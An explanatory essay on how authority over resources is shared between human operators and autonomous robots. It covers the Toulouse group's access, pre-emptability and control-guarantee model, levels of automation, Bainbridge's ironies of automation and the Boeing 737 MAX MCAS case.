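# Sharing authority between human operators and autonomous robots

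## How a person and a robot share control

Many machines, including airliners with autopilots, drones, undersea vehicles, ground robots and partly automated cars, take commands both from a person and from software that can choose its own actions. This raises the problem of who controls what, and when. *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) describes a mission where this problem arises. A ground robot has found a target, and a remote operator is steering it by joystick to get a better look. When the battery runs low, the robot's software starts driving it back to base. The operator keeps steering towards the target, so the robot receives two reasonable commands and cannot follow both.

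Engineers call a robot and its operator a human-machine system. It consists of the operator, who supervises or steers the robot, the decision software, the physical machine, and the interface, meaning the screen, alarms and joystick that carry commands to the robot and information back to the operator. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, describe the system as two agents acting on one physical system, which also undergoes events that neither agent controls, such as failures. They count an autopilot as an agent because it can change its own settings without the pilot's consent, and sometimes despite what the pilot does. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, point out that the pilot and the autopilot also work from different sensors, logic and knowledge, so they can easily arrive at different actions.

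Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, call a machine autonomous only if its own software assesses the situation, plans and decides, though people use the word for almost anything that runs unattended. They use "automation" for a fixed sequence of steps that replaces a person doing routine work. A cruise missile flies unaided but is automatic by this definition, because people made all the choices before launch. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, illustrate the difference with household appliances. A toaster that measured browning would have a little autonomy, whereas an ordinary one heats every kind of bread for the same time, including the kinds that burn easily. A clothes dryer with a moisture sensor adjusts its heat as the clothes dry, but its owner can set it to a fixed heat instead, so the same machine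 can have more autonomy on some days than on others.

Goodrich and colleagues also offer a measure of how much help a machine needs. They consider every course of events that the robot's program can produce from any starting state within a time limit, and call the share that reaches the goal fulfilment. A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool scores 1, the maximum, if the air conditioner is strong enough, because it succeeds from every starting temperature. A robot on a search mission can do far more than a thermostat, but it fails more often, so a person has to be ready to help.

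Tessier and Dehais give three reasons for keeping a human operator: programs cannot cope with situations that nobody designed them for, some decisions (military ones, for instance) must be made by a person, and a person must be able to take over from the software. The first reason is weaker now than it was in 2012, but the need for a person to make certain decisions does not depend on how good the software is. The operator cannot steer everything by hand, however, because radio links have delays or drop out and operators get busy with other things, so the robot has to manage alone for a while.

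Two agents can share control by acting on the same control at the same time, or trade control by taking turns. In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) explain sharing with the example of two people carrying a table, each of whom affects its path. If a plain wagon replaced one of them, nobody would say it controlled the table, because it would only bear weight. If the wagon had sensors and could steer around obstacles, it would share control with the person. A bystander who calls out "turn around" also affects the path, but Flemisch and colleagues advise against stretching "shared control" that far without saying so, because engineers mostly use the term for physical action on a common control device.

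The choice between sharing and trading control affects the computer's role. A computer that shares control can extend the operator's abilities or lighten the work. One that receives a task in trade can replace the operator for that task or serve as a backup in case the operator fails. Mercier and colleagues define a resource as anything an agent can control or need for a task, from energy to a piece of information. They treat the ground robot's steering as a resource that two agents cannot use at the same time. Steering therefore suits trading, but problems start when a trade happens without the operator noticing.

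What the two agents disagree about also matters. Flemisch and colleagues separate control (moment-to-moment direction and stability) from guidance (the next manoeuvre) and navigation (the route). The operator of the ground robot was busy with control while the software changed the route, so their disagreement was about navigation, even though it showed up at the joystick.

### Who may change the robot's autonomy

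Tessier and Dehais sort designs by who or what can change the machine's level of autonomy.

Under adaptive autonomy, only the robot can change how control is shared. It might work unaided until its software meets a problem, then ask the operator for help. Reactions can be faster than under human control. But operators cannot step in unless the robot requests help, even if they see it doing something wrong.

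Under adjustable autonomy, the operator alone decides who has control. The operator can study the situation, anticipate trouble and take over, but the mission then depends on their speed and judgement, and a slow or mistaken intervention can make things worse.

With mixed initiative, both the person and the robot can change the robot's autonomy, so each task can go to whichever of them suits it better at the time. Tessier and Dehais think this is the best approach if designers tune it properly. Its weak point is handling disagreement between the person and the robot. They discuss one model in which people and software could pass decisions to each other and compare their answers to detect differences, but its designers did not say whose answer to use. Another project gave each task to the agent with the better record of success, but such a record combines results from very different situations.

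The ground robot is mixed-initiative in this sense, since the operator may take the joystick and the software may send the robot home. The older literature uses terms loosely, though. *Premières pistes pour l'autonomie adaptative sans niveaux* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008) treats "adjustable" and "adaptive" as synonyms in its abstract but distinguishes them in the text.

### Levels of automation

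In the 1970s human divers were nearing the limits of depth, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed alone. The realistic course was to add some computer help to vehicles that people operated remotely. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the ways of doing this, and their scale of ten levels became the best known in the field. In the condensed form that appears in *Autonomy*, a survey of work on human-robot interaction, it runs roughly as follows:

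1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It cuts the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports if the person asks.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether to report.
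10. It decides and acts alone, taking no account of the person.

Goodrich and colleagues observe that the scale assumes the machine has some ability and describes its relationship with the person: who starts an action, who ends it and who may intervene. A high level therefore does not mean that the machine is clever. Designers had traditionally given each task wholly to the person or wholly to the machine. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), interest in the middle levels grew because they were expected to keep operators involved and so better able to follow what was going on.

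The scale describes a single task better than a whole robot. A ground robot might rate near the top for avoiding obstacles and at the bottom for identifying a target, so an average rating for the robot would describe neither task. *Autonomy* credits this point to Miller and Parasuraman.

Tessier (Onera, the French aerospace laboratory), Dehais (the aeronautical institute ISAE) and their colleagues in Toulouse have four complaints about scales of this kind. The agents' roles cannot change within a level. There are too few levels for the variety of situations in a mission. The scales have no rule for when to switch levels. And they are either very abstract, leaving out the environment and the mission, or useful for only one system.

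The ground robot shows why it matters that the scale has no rule for moving between levels. While the operator steers by joystick, the robot is at level 1. When its software starts the return to base and puts a notice on the screen, it is at something like level 7. The jump between these levels is the dangerous part. Mercier and colleagues also objected in 2008 to the order of the levels. A robot whose software can handle high-level analysis may still lose some basic function, and it then needs the operator just as much as a robot lower on the scale does.

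Some of this criticism is a little unfair to Sheridan and Verplank, who were setting out design options, not rules for a robot to follow in mid-mission. Applying the levels task by task also answers much of the complaint that there are too few of them. But Tessier and Dehais note that finding the best agent for a task is itself a problem, and Mercier and colleagues worry that dividing control by task loses sight of the whole mission. Neither point provides a rule for switching. The Toulouse group responded by replacing levels with authority, an agent's right to control a resource against another agent.

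### Modes and surprises

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to commands and events. In manual mode, the joystick steers the ground robot, while in supervised mode the software steers and the operator watches. An aircraft autopilot has many modes, such as holding a heading, climbing and levelling off. Usually the pilot changes the mode, but an event such as excessive speed can also change it automatically. Pizziol and colleagues call such a change "hidden" if the interface doesn't show it, and "unseen" if the interface shows it but the pilot misses it.

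Keeping up with these changes takes situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. The operator of the ground robot needs to notice the battery warning, understand that a low battery sends the robot home, and foresee that the robot is about to turn round. An operator who manages only part of this can still go wrong, for instance by seeing the warning without realising that it is connected to the steering.

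An automation surprise is an event in which the machine does something its operator did not expect and cannot explain. It can happen even when nothing is broken. Tessier and Dehais give the example of an autopilot that disconnects without the crew knowing, which leaves nobody in control of the aircraft. They trace such surprises to a plan that the agents are no longer following, to an operator's faulty situation awareness, or to both.

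### How to read a Petri net

The Toulouse group looks for such situations in advance by modeling the person and the machine as a Petri net, a diagram that uses moving tokens to show what can happen next. Circles, called places, stand for states, and bars, called transitions, stand for actions or events. Arrows connect places to transitions and transitions to places. A token in a place means that the state holds now. A transition can fire only if every place with an arrow to that transition holds a token. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places that the transition's arrows lead to.

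Suppose that Ann and Ben share a door that either of them can lock. One token tracks the door. Another tracks what Ben believes about the door. The net has three transitions:

| Transition | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| Ben locks | Door unlocked; Ben believes unlocked | Door locked; Ben believes locked |
| Ben unlocks | Door locked; Ben believes locked | Door unlocked; Ben believes unlocked |
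| Ann locks | Door unlocked | Door locked |

At the start, the door is unlocked and Ben knows it. If Ben locks it, both tokens move, and he can unlock it again later. If Ann instead locks the door while Ben is out, only the door's token moves, so the door is locked but Ben believes it is unlocked. "Ben locks" and "Ann locks" cannot fire because both need an unlocked door. "Ben unlocks" cannot fire because it needs Ben to believe that the door is locked, even though he has the key. Every transition is now dead, meaning it can never fire again, and the net is in deadlock, meaning no transition in it can fire.

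Being dead is worse than being blocked, because a dead action can never fire. When Ben has locked the door, "Ann locks" is only blocked, since he may unlock the door and make it possible again.

In symbols, M(p) is the number of tokens in place p, and transition t takes in(p, t) tokens from that place and puts out(p, t) tokens there. Transition t can fire when M(p) ≥ in(p, t) for every place p, and afterwards each place holds M(p) − in(p, t) + out(p, t) tokens. If the places are listed in the order door unlocked, door locked, Ben believes unlocked, Ben believes locked, the start is (1, 0, 1, 0). Ben's locking the door leads to (0, 1, 0, 1), and Ann's locking it leads to the dead end, (0, 1, 1, 0). The Toulouse group's nets add the condition that the event attached to a transition must occur before the transition fires.

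In reality, Ben would try the handle and discover that the door was locked. Adding that action to the net, so that it moved his token to "believes locked", would keep "Ben unlocks" possible. Taking away Ann's right to lock the door on her own would also work. *What the heck is it doing?* proposes the same repairs for machines, either informing the other agent of the change or allowing only changes that both agents make together. Informing is the less reliable repair when the other agent is a person, because people miss or misread messages.

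If the robot's software takes Ann's place and the operator takes Ben's, the locked door becomes a mode change that the operator does not know about. A reader can spot the false belief in the diagram, but Pizziol and colleagues argue that listing every such mismatch in advance is hardly possible. A computer can search the net for dead transitions, and this search does not depend on what the labels mean.

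## What authority means and how it differs from autonomy

Authority, in the Toulouse group's sense, always involves two agents and something that both might need. Tessier and Dehais define agent X as having authority over resource R, relative to agent Y, if X can control R to Y's detriment. The detriment may be only that Y has to do without the resource for a while. For example, an autopilot that is flying an aircraft to a chosen altitude has authority over the control surfaces. If the crew disconnect it, they take over both that authority and the job of reaching the altitude, as Mercier and colleagues explain.

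Who has authority over a robot therefore depends on the resource and on which two agents are being compared. An operator might have the right to take the robot's camera from its software but not from a mission commander. Three agents make three pairs, so a full description of authority over a robot with ten resources would need thirty entries, one for each pair and resource.

### Access, pre-emptability and control guarantee

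Tessier and Dehais present three levels of authority over a resource, each stronger than the last. An agent with access may use the resource to pursue a goal, but has to wait if the other agent is already using it. Pre-emptability is the right to take the resource from the other agent at any time. A control guarantee means that once an agent has the resource, the other agent cannot take it away.

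In *Détection et résolution de conflits d'autorité dans un système homme-robot*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais say that agent X has a control guarantee if the other agent, Y, has no pre-emptability. A designer who wants the operator to keep the camera for as long as it takes to inspect a target must therefore remove the software's right to take the camera.

Pre-emption makes sense only for a resource that one agent at a time can use, such as the robot's steering. Mercier and colleagues call such a resource non-shareable. A camera is less simple. The operator and the software can both use the same picture, but the camera can point only one way, so what they compete for is the pointing. (Even steering can count as shareable if a computer blends the two agents' commands into one.)

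### The six joint states

An agent's authority over a resource has one of three values: no access, access or pre-emptability. Two agents could therefore have nine combinations, but the model uses only six. It leaves out the three in which neither agent has pre-emptability and at least one has no access, because they would add little. For example, if the software may never point a robot's camera, the operator never has to wait for the software, so access is as good as pre-emptability. If neither agent had access, the robot would have no reason to carry the camera.

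The table applies the six states to a camera that the software uses to look for obstacles and the operator uses to inspect targets.

| Software / operator | What the software may do | What the operator may do |
|---|---|---|
| No access / pre-emptability | Never point the camera, even when it is idle | Point it at any time |
| Access / pre-emptability | Use it when the operator has released it, but lose it whenever the operator takes it back | Take it at any time and keep it |
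| Access / access | Use it when the operator has released it, then keep it until finished | Use it when the software has released it, then keep it until finished |
| Pre-emptability / pre-emptability | Take it at any time, but lose it at any time | Take it at any time, but lose it at any time |
| Pre-emptability / access | Take it at any time and keep it | Use it when the software has released it, but lose it whenever the software takes it back |
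| Pre-emptability / no access | Point it at any time | Never point it, even when it is idle |

Mercier and colleagues use access / pre-emptability for the steering in their worked example. The robot drives itself until the operator moves the joystick, and then the operator's command takes priority.

When both agents have access, they take turns. If the operator is inspecting a target when the software needs to look at the track ahead, the software has to wait until the operator releases the camera. Later, the operator may have to wait for the software. Tessier and Dehais call this cooperation, and it protects each agent's work from interruption. But neither agent has to release a resource when the other needs it, so an operator absorbed in a target could leave the robot without a view of the track indefinitely. With two resources, the agents could also block each other. If the operator has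 the camera and is waiting for the steering, while the software has the steering and is waiting for the camera, neither will get what it needs. This is a deadlock, as with Ann and Ben's door, but here it can happen even if both agents know what is going on.

When both agents have pre-emptability, neither has to wait, but neither can be sure of finishing. The operator points the camera at the target, the software turns it back to the track, and the operator turns it to the target again. Each move is within the agent's rights, and no rule ends the exchange, though an operator who notices what is happening may give up. Tessier and Dehais call this competition and warn that it can make the system inefficient or even dangerous.

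These two states also show that the three rights do not form a strict order. Under access / access, neither agent can interrupt the other, so each has a control guarantee without pre-emptability. Under pre-emptability / pre-emptability, each can interrupt the other, so neither has a guarantee. An agent is in the strongest position only when it has both pre-emptability and a control guarantee, which means that the other agent has at most access.

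Mercier and colleagues hold that one agent's gain in authority is the other's loss. For example, the software can rise from access to pre-emptability while the operator stays at access, but the operator then loses the guarantee because the software can now interrupt. Pre-emptabilities and guarantees add up to two in every row of the table. Access / access has two guarantees, pre-emptability / pre-emptability has two pre-emptabilities, and in the other rows one agent has one of each. Moving an agent from no access to access doesn't change this total, but it ends the other agent's exclusive use.

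The group's Petri net for authority has one place for each of the six states and a single token. Each transition raises or lowers one agent's authority by one step, so going from the top row of the table to the bottom takes four transitions. Every route passes through either access / access or pre-emptability / pre-emptability, and a designer who wants to transfer all authority over the camera has to decide which of these is safer. Lowering the operator's authority first lets whoever has the camera keep it for the moment, while raising the software's authority first lets either take it from the other.

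### The case for designing around authority

Tessier and Dehais argue that designers should work with authority instead of autonomy. Spelled out, their argument has five premises:

1. A person and a machine can do more together than separately, so both will need some of the same resources.
2. Either of them can fail, though designers often neglect the operator's failures.
3. When both decide and act at once they can come into conflict, and an unexpected or misunderstood change of authority can be catastrophic.
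4. Designers therefore need a concept that covers what each agent may do to the other.
5. Autonomy concerns only the machine, whereas authority covers both agents in the same terms.

Tessier and Dehais leave premise 4 unstated, but their argument needs it, and it seems right. Premise 5 is more doubtful, because they themselves mention that autonomy can be a relation (X is autonomous with respect to Y about goal G), in which case it is not about the machine alone. In 2008, Mercier and colleagues credited Sheridan and Verplank's scale with fitting this view of autonomy.

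Autonomy describes how far a robot can pursue a goal without its operator's supervision. Complete autonomy is the extreme case, in which the robot makes no use of the operator at all. But a robot's autonomy does not determine who controls a shared resource, such as a camera, when both need it. Designers therefore also need to know what happens when the operator is present and wants something other than what the robot is doing.

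Authority and autonomy can vary independently. Suppose a robot's software can plan and carry out a whole search mission. One design might let the operator take over the steering at any time, while another might make the operator wait until the software releases it. The robot is equally autonomous in both designs, but the operator has less authority in the second. A lorry's speed limiter has hardly any autonomy, because it does one simple thing, yet the driver cannot take the throttle back from it above the speed limit. Designers who look only for highly autonomous machines will therefore miss some that have authority over their operators.

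Authority is also an incomplete description, because it leaves out competence. The table would be the same whether the software was excellent or terrible at spotting obstacles. Authority can replace autonomy as a way of describing who may take what from whom, but a designer still has to find out what each agent can do.

### Equal terms and unequal standing

The top and bottom rows of the table are identical except that the words "software" and "operator" are swapped, and the model makes no distinction between them. If the resource were a weapon, the difference would matter a great deal, because a court can try a person who fires a weapon wrongly but not a piece of software. One could therefore object that describing both agents in equal terms hides the fact that only the operator can be held accountable for what happens.

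In *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, Gros, Tessier and Pichevin say that these robots have autonomy of means only. A robot may work out how to reach a goal, but people set the goal. The paper treats the robot as a tool as long as the operator has authority over it. The operator is then responsible for accidents under vicarious liability, the legal principle that makes one party answer for what another does on its behalf.

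They find it harder to say who is responsible when the robot has taken authority from the operator. They tentatively propose a contract between the two, with clauses based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. An agent that broke a clause would lose its authority and bear moral responsibility for any accident that followed. Each agent would also have to watch the other. An agent that detected the other aiming at a civilian and did nothing would be as responsible as the one that fired.

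Even under this contract, the operator would face legal consequences, whereas engineers would replace the part of the robot's program or hardware that caused the behaviour. The repair may prevent another accident, but it does not help the people already harmed. Calling the robot "responsible" means little more than calling it faulty, and a person must still be accountable for sending it.

The definition of authority still holds despite the objection, because it only describes who can take a resource from whom. But the model doesn't specify who ought to have authority. Designers have to add that themselves, for instance by ruling out some rows of the table for some resources, so that software never has pre-emptability over a trigger. Although the model describes the operator and the robot in the same terms, the Toulouse group did not infer that they have equal standing. In 2008 Mercier and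 colleagues kept the operator as master of the mission, with the robot continually adjusting its plan to the operator's. Gros and colleagues would give the robot more power, letting it take authority from an operator who was too tired or stressed to carry out the mission.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

In everyday speech, being "in charge" of a machine can mean several things. Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012) separate four of these meanings in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, mostly with automated cars in mind.

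- Ability is having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. It includes having enough time and the right tools.
- Authority is what an agent may or may not do. The designer usually settles this in advance.
- Control is influencing the situation so that it develops, or stays, as the agent prefers.
- Responsibility is a duty that someone gives the agent beforehand, and also the agent's accountability afterwards.

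Authority does not always come with greater ability or with control. An airline captain can take over from the co-pilot at any time, even if the co-pilot is better able to handle the situation. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger et al., 2024) describes people "on the loop", who supervise a machine and may intervene but do not direct each of its actions. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer et al., 2024), an agent controls a situation only if its influence passes a threshold. Somebody steering a small boat in a violent storm may influence its path without controlling it.

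This notion of authority differs a little from the Toulouse one because it is a permission, which an agent could have without a rival, whereas the Toulouse definition always involves a second agent who may lose out. But Flemisch and colleagues also recognise an authority to change who has control, which is close to pre-emptability. In one of their examples, the driver may shift control between person and car in either direction, while the car may only propose a shift.

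They ask designers to keep the four consistent. An agent should be responsible only for what it has the authority to control, and should have that authority only over what it is able to control:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The agent that had more control should also carry more responsibility, and this has to hold for each task separately. An operator with complete authority over the camera and none over the steering should not be responsible for a collision, even if the operator seems to have a lot of authority overall. When the agent is a machine, Flemisch and colleagues place its share of responsibility with the people and organisations behind it, which partly answers the objection about unequal standing.

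Abilities change with the situation, so a consistent design can become inconsistent. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a difficult driving environment in which the person can handle only 20 to 40% of the control and the automation has to supply the rest. A rule that let the driver switch to fully manual driving there would give the driver authority without ability, though the same rule might be fine on an easy road.

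Responsibility without authority first harms the person who has it. Suppose an operator is answerable for identifying targets, but the software has the camera and a control guarantee. The operator may see a mistake coming and have no right to prevent it. Blaming the operator afterwards would be unfair, and it would not make the next mission safer, because the operator could not have done anything differently. Flemisch and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a machine does the whole task while the human keeps all the responsibility.

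Authority without ability endangers the mission more directly. Software with a faulty sensor and pre-emptability over the camera can take the camera from an operator who was using it well. An operator whose video has frozen can take over steering from software that was avoiding obstacles well. In both cases the agent is permitted to take control, so checking permissions would not reveal the problem.

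Changes in ability over time complicate the consistency rule. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues discuss a drunk driver who causes an accident. At the moment of the crash, the driver may be unable to perceive the danger or do anything about it, so responsibility seems to exceed ability. Yet the driver is to blame for choosing to drink before driving. The rule can cover this case if it counts abilities that the person had earlier and gave up. Otherwise, it would excuse anyone who made themselves incapable in advance.

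### Three hard cases

The earlier example of an automation surprise, an autopilot that disconnects without the crew knowing, also tests the definition of authority. Mercier and colleagues described this case in two 2010 papers, writing in English that no agent "has" authority any more and in French that no agent exercises it. The French wording fits their model better, because none of the model's six states leaves both agents without rights, and the crew may take the controls at any instant. The crew has authority but is not using it, so no one has control. The model's Petri net for authority would show nothing wrong, but the model also has a separate net for each resource that tracks whether anyone is using it, and that net would show that the flight controls have no user.

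Flemisch and colleagues call this a control deficit, in which the human and the machine each act as though the other were in control. In a control surplus, each acts as though it were in control itself. They consider the deficit more critical in a car, since a car that nobody controls may crash. Whether the crew of the aircraft are to blame depends on how the autopilot disconnected. The crew know how to fly, but ability in Flemisch's sense includes perceiving the situation. If the autopilot disconnected silently, they lacked part of that ability, and it would be inconsistent to hold them fully responsible. If an alarm sounded and they missed it, their responsibility is harder to judge.

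An operator can also have a right to override without having time to use it. Suppose that a robot will hit a wall in one second, and that its remote operator has the right to take the steering but needs two seconds to notice, decide and move the joystick. The Toulouse definition is ambiguous about whether this operator has authority. Its general statement requires that X *can* control the resource, which the operator cannot do in time. But its grades are rights, and the operator has the right. It seems better to go by the rights, because otherwise an operator could gain or lose authority whenever their reaction time changed, and authority would be hard to distinguish from ability. On this reading, a right to override is not by itself evidence of safety.

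For Flemisch and colleagues, the problem in this case is that the operator's authority exceeds their ability, which includes having enough time to act. They accepted this inconsistency in HAVEit, a European project on highly automated vehicles. In one emergency design, the car took over completely because the driver would have reacted too slowly. The driver still kept the right to take back control, because legal rules at the time required that drivers could always override the automation. That may be a reasonable compromise if the driver is not responsible for the seconds in which overriding was impossible. If a court reasoned that the driver "could have intervened", the right to override would have harmed the driver more than it helped.

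A radio link failure causes a different problem. Suppose the link fails while the operator is steering, and the operator has pre-emptability over the steering while the software has access. If the software strictly follows the table, it must wait for the operator to release the steering, but the operator cannot send the release, so the robot could wait forever. Mercier and colleagues avoided this in their 2008 paper by treating the operator as a resource too. When the link fails, that resource disappears, and the robot takes over again with a plan it kept up to date while the operator was driving.

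The 2010 model supports this solution with a general rule that if a resource disappears, whatever depends on it disappears too. Manual steering depends on the operator, so it ends when the link breaks, and the steering becomes free. The software then needs only access to use it. This is better than giving the software pre-emptability in case the link breaks, because the software could also use pre-emptability against the operator while the link was working.

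The operator still has authority as a right, and may take the steering back when the link returns. Until then the operator cannot control the robot, so should not be responsible for what it does. A commander who knowingly sent the robot into a valley with no radio reception has less of an excuse, like a driver who drank before setting off. A link can also fail in only one direction. If the operator's commands stop arriving but the video continues, the software will take over, but the operator will see the robot moving and may believe the joystick is still steering it.

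## Why human failures are planned for less than machine failures

When the ground robot's radio link breaks, its software stops relying on the operator and drives the robot itself. But if the link is fine and the operator is exhausted or has misread the map, the software still treats the operator as available. Many designs have a gap like this. Engineers work out how a machine can fail and provide a fallback for each failure, but the fallback is often the operator, and there is often no plan for what happens if the operator fails too.

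Tessier and Dehais call the relationship between operator and robot "dissymmetric" for this reason. They argue that a robot that can change its own autonomy should have some model of its operator's abilities and current state. Researchers rarely supply one and tend to treat the operator as an infallible last resort. Exceptions include robots with a model of the tasks their operator can perform, and newer designs that use eye tracking or physiological measurements to detect an operator in difficulty.

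This complaint makes a factual claim, that designers neglect human failures, and a normative one, that human and machine failures deserve the same analysis. Tessier and Dehais base the factual claim on their reading of robotics research up to 2012, not on a count of real designs, so it is hard to know how widely it holds. It needs some qualification in aviation, where US rules for airliners require manufacturers to design controls and warnings that minimise crew errors. But when manufacturers calculate the probability of a dangerous failure, they may assume that the crew will respond correctly and in time.

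One reason is that human errors are hard to quantify. Engineers can test a thousand sensors and count how many break, but a pilot's chance of making a mistake depends on training, tiredness and whatever else is going on in the cockpit. In 2002, a joint study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, says that better methods probably existed by then, but that the FAA still did not require manufacturers to use them.

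The case for analysing human failures as thoroughly as machine failures depends on the operator's role in safety, not just on the fact that human failures now get less attention. If the operator had little to do with safety, a designer might reasonably argue that human failures are too varied to be worth analysing. But when the operator is the fallback, an accident requires both a machine failure and a failed rescue, so halving the share of rescues that fail prevents as many accidents as halving the number of machine failures. A designer who leaves the operator out of the calculation is assuming that every rescue succeeds. Analysing both agents equally means asking how each can fail, who would notice, and what would happen next, though the methods can differ.

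### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) noted that designers automate routine work because they consider operators unreliable, yet rely on the same operators for the hardest parts, which the designers could not work out how to automate.

Operators who only monitor an automated process lose their skill through lack of practice. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where an experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may control the process like a beginner. It is then hard to tell whether the original fault or the operator's clumsy corrections are making the process behave oddly. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual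 after losing some of it through lack of practice.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall most easily what they use often, and they remember little of what they learn in a classroom unless they practice it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have the same skills. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency cannot prepare this way.

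Watching for failures is difficult too. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to failures, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some managers made operators keep a log of readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking the software's decisions is harder still, because designers often automate decisions that a computer can make faster and with more information than a person can.

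Operators also watch a machine less closely the more reliable it has been, and there is some evidence that their attention drops further when they have other manual work to do. The riskiest machines are therefore those reliable enough that people stop watching them but not reliable enough to be safe unwatched. A car's automatic gearbox, by contrast, fails so rarely that drivers don't need to monitor it.

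Some failures are so rare that most operators never see one. Boeing reported 25 occasions in 17 years when the stall warning on a 737 went off during or shortly after take-off, mostly because of faulty sensors. The fleet flew more than 240 million hours in that time, or about one warning every 9.6 million hours. A pilot who flew 20,000 hours in a career would have about a 1 in 480 chance of getting such a warning outside a simulator.

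Automation can also hide a developing failure. Bainbridge warned that a control system may compensate for a fault until it no longer can, and that only then will the operator see any sign of trouble. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes a 1985 case in which an engine failed on a Boeing 747 at 41,000 feet and the autopilot lowered the left wing to compensate. The pilots concentrated on their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled right and dived, and the captain did not regain control until 9,500 feet.

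Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them practice in simulators. Simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of responses to particular faults. The most successful automation may require the most training, because its operators get the least practice. If a failure develops within seconds, the automatic response must be reliable. If designers couldn't make it reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they should not build the plant.

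Her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies. It does not measure how often operators fail when they have to take over from the machine, or show that automation makes systems more dangerous overall. Whether it does depends on how much the machine improves and how much the operator gets worse.

### A worked example

Suppose that a robot fails once in 1,000 missions, and that the mission is lost unless the operator rescues it. All the numbers in this example are invented. The chance of losing a mission is

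P(robot fails) × P(operator does not rescue it, given that the robot has failed)

The table applies this to 100,000 missions, in which the robot fails 100 times.

| Operator | Missions lost | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No operator | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rescues every failure | 0 | None |
| Rescues 90% | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rescues 50% | 50 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Rescues 90% in clear weather but 10% in dust storms, which cause half the failures | 50 | 1 in 2,000 |

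A designer who assumes every rescue succeeds will predict no losses. Assuming a 90% rescue rate instead gives 10 losses, which may still be acceptable, but the designer needs to know about them to decide.

In the last row, the robot's and the operator's failures are correlated. A dust storm blinds the robot's sensors, causing it to fail, and also obscures the video the operator needs to rescue it. The operator misses 5 of the 50 failures in clear weather and 45 of the 50 in dust storms. A designer who tested operators only in clear weather would measure a 90% rescue rate and predict 10 losses instead of 50. Adding a second operator who watches the same video would help little.

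The formula also shows how much the loss of skill in Bainbridge's argument can matter. Suppose that engineers make the robot ten times more reliable, so that it fails once in 10,000 missions, but the operator gets less practice and rescues 50% of failures instead of 90%. The rate of lost missions falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, which makes the system twice as safe rather than ten times as safe. If the operator could no longer rescue any failures, the system would be only as safe as before. In this example, loss of skill can therefore cancel out the benefit of a better robot, but it can't make the system less safe.

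An operator can also cause losses by intervening when nothing is wrong. If the original robot's operator mistakenly takes over and ruins one in 2,000 of the missions that were going well, that adds about 50 losses per 100,000 missions. With a 90% rescue rate, the total is about 60, which is still better than the 100 losses without an operator. With a 50% rescue rate, the total is about 100, so the operator provides no benefit. A complete analysis has to count both mistaken interventions and missed rescues.

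### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on pilots to rescue the 737 MAX promptly. The FAA approved the airliner in 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the wing was already meeting the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. If this angle gets too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter the engines' nose-up push.

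MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts a nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but it did not interrupt MCAS.

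The pilots and MCAS thus both had pre-emptability over the stabiliser, so each could keep taking control of it from the other. The surest way for pilots to stop this was to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. They then had to adjust the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

Boeing did consider what would happen if MCAS operated when it should not. According to the NTSB, its safety assessment relied on four assumptions about the pilots:

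- They would easily recognise the problem, and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the controls, for instance by adjusting the stabiliser.
- They would follow the emergency procedures that they had learned by heart.

Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them. Indonesia's transport safety committee later told victims' families that the assumptions had followed industry guidelines but were incorrect (The Jakarta Post, *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash*, 2019).

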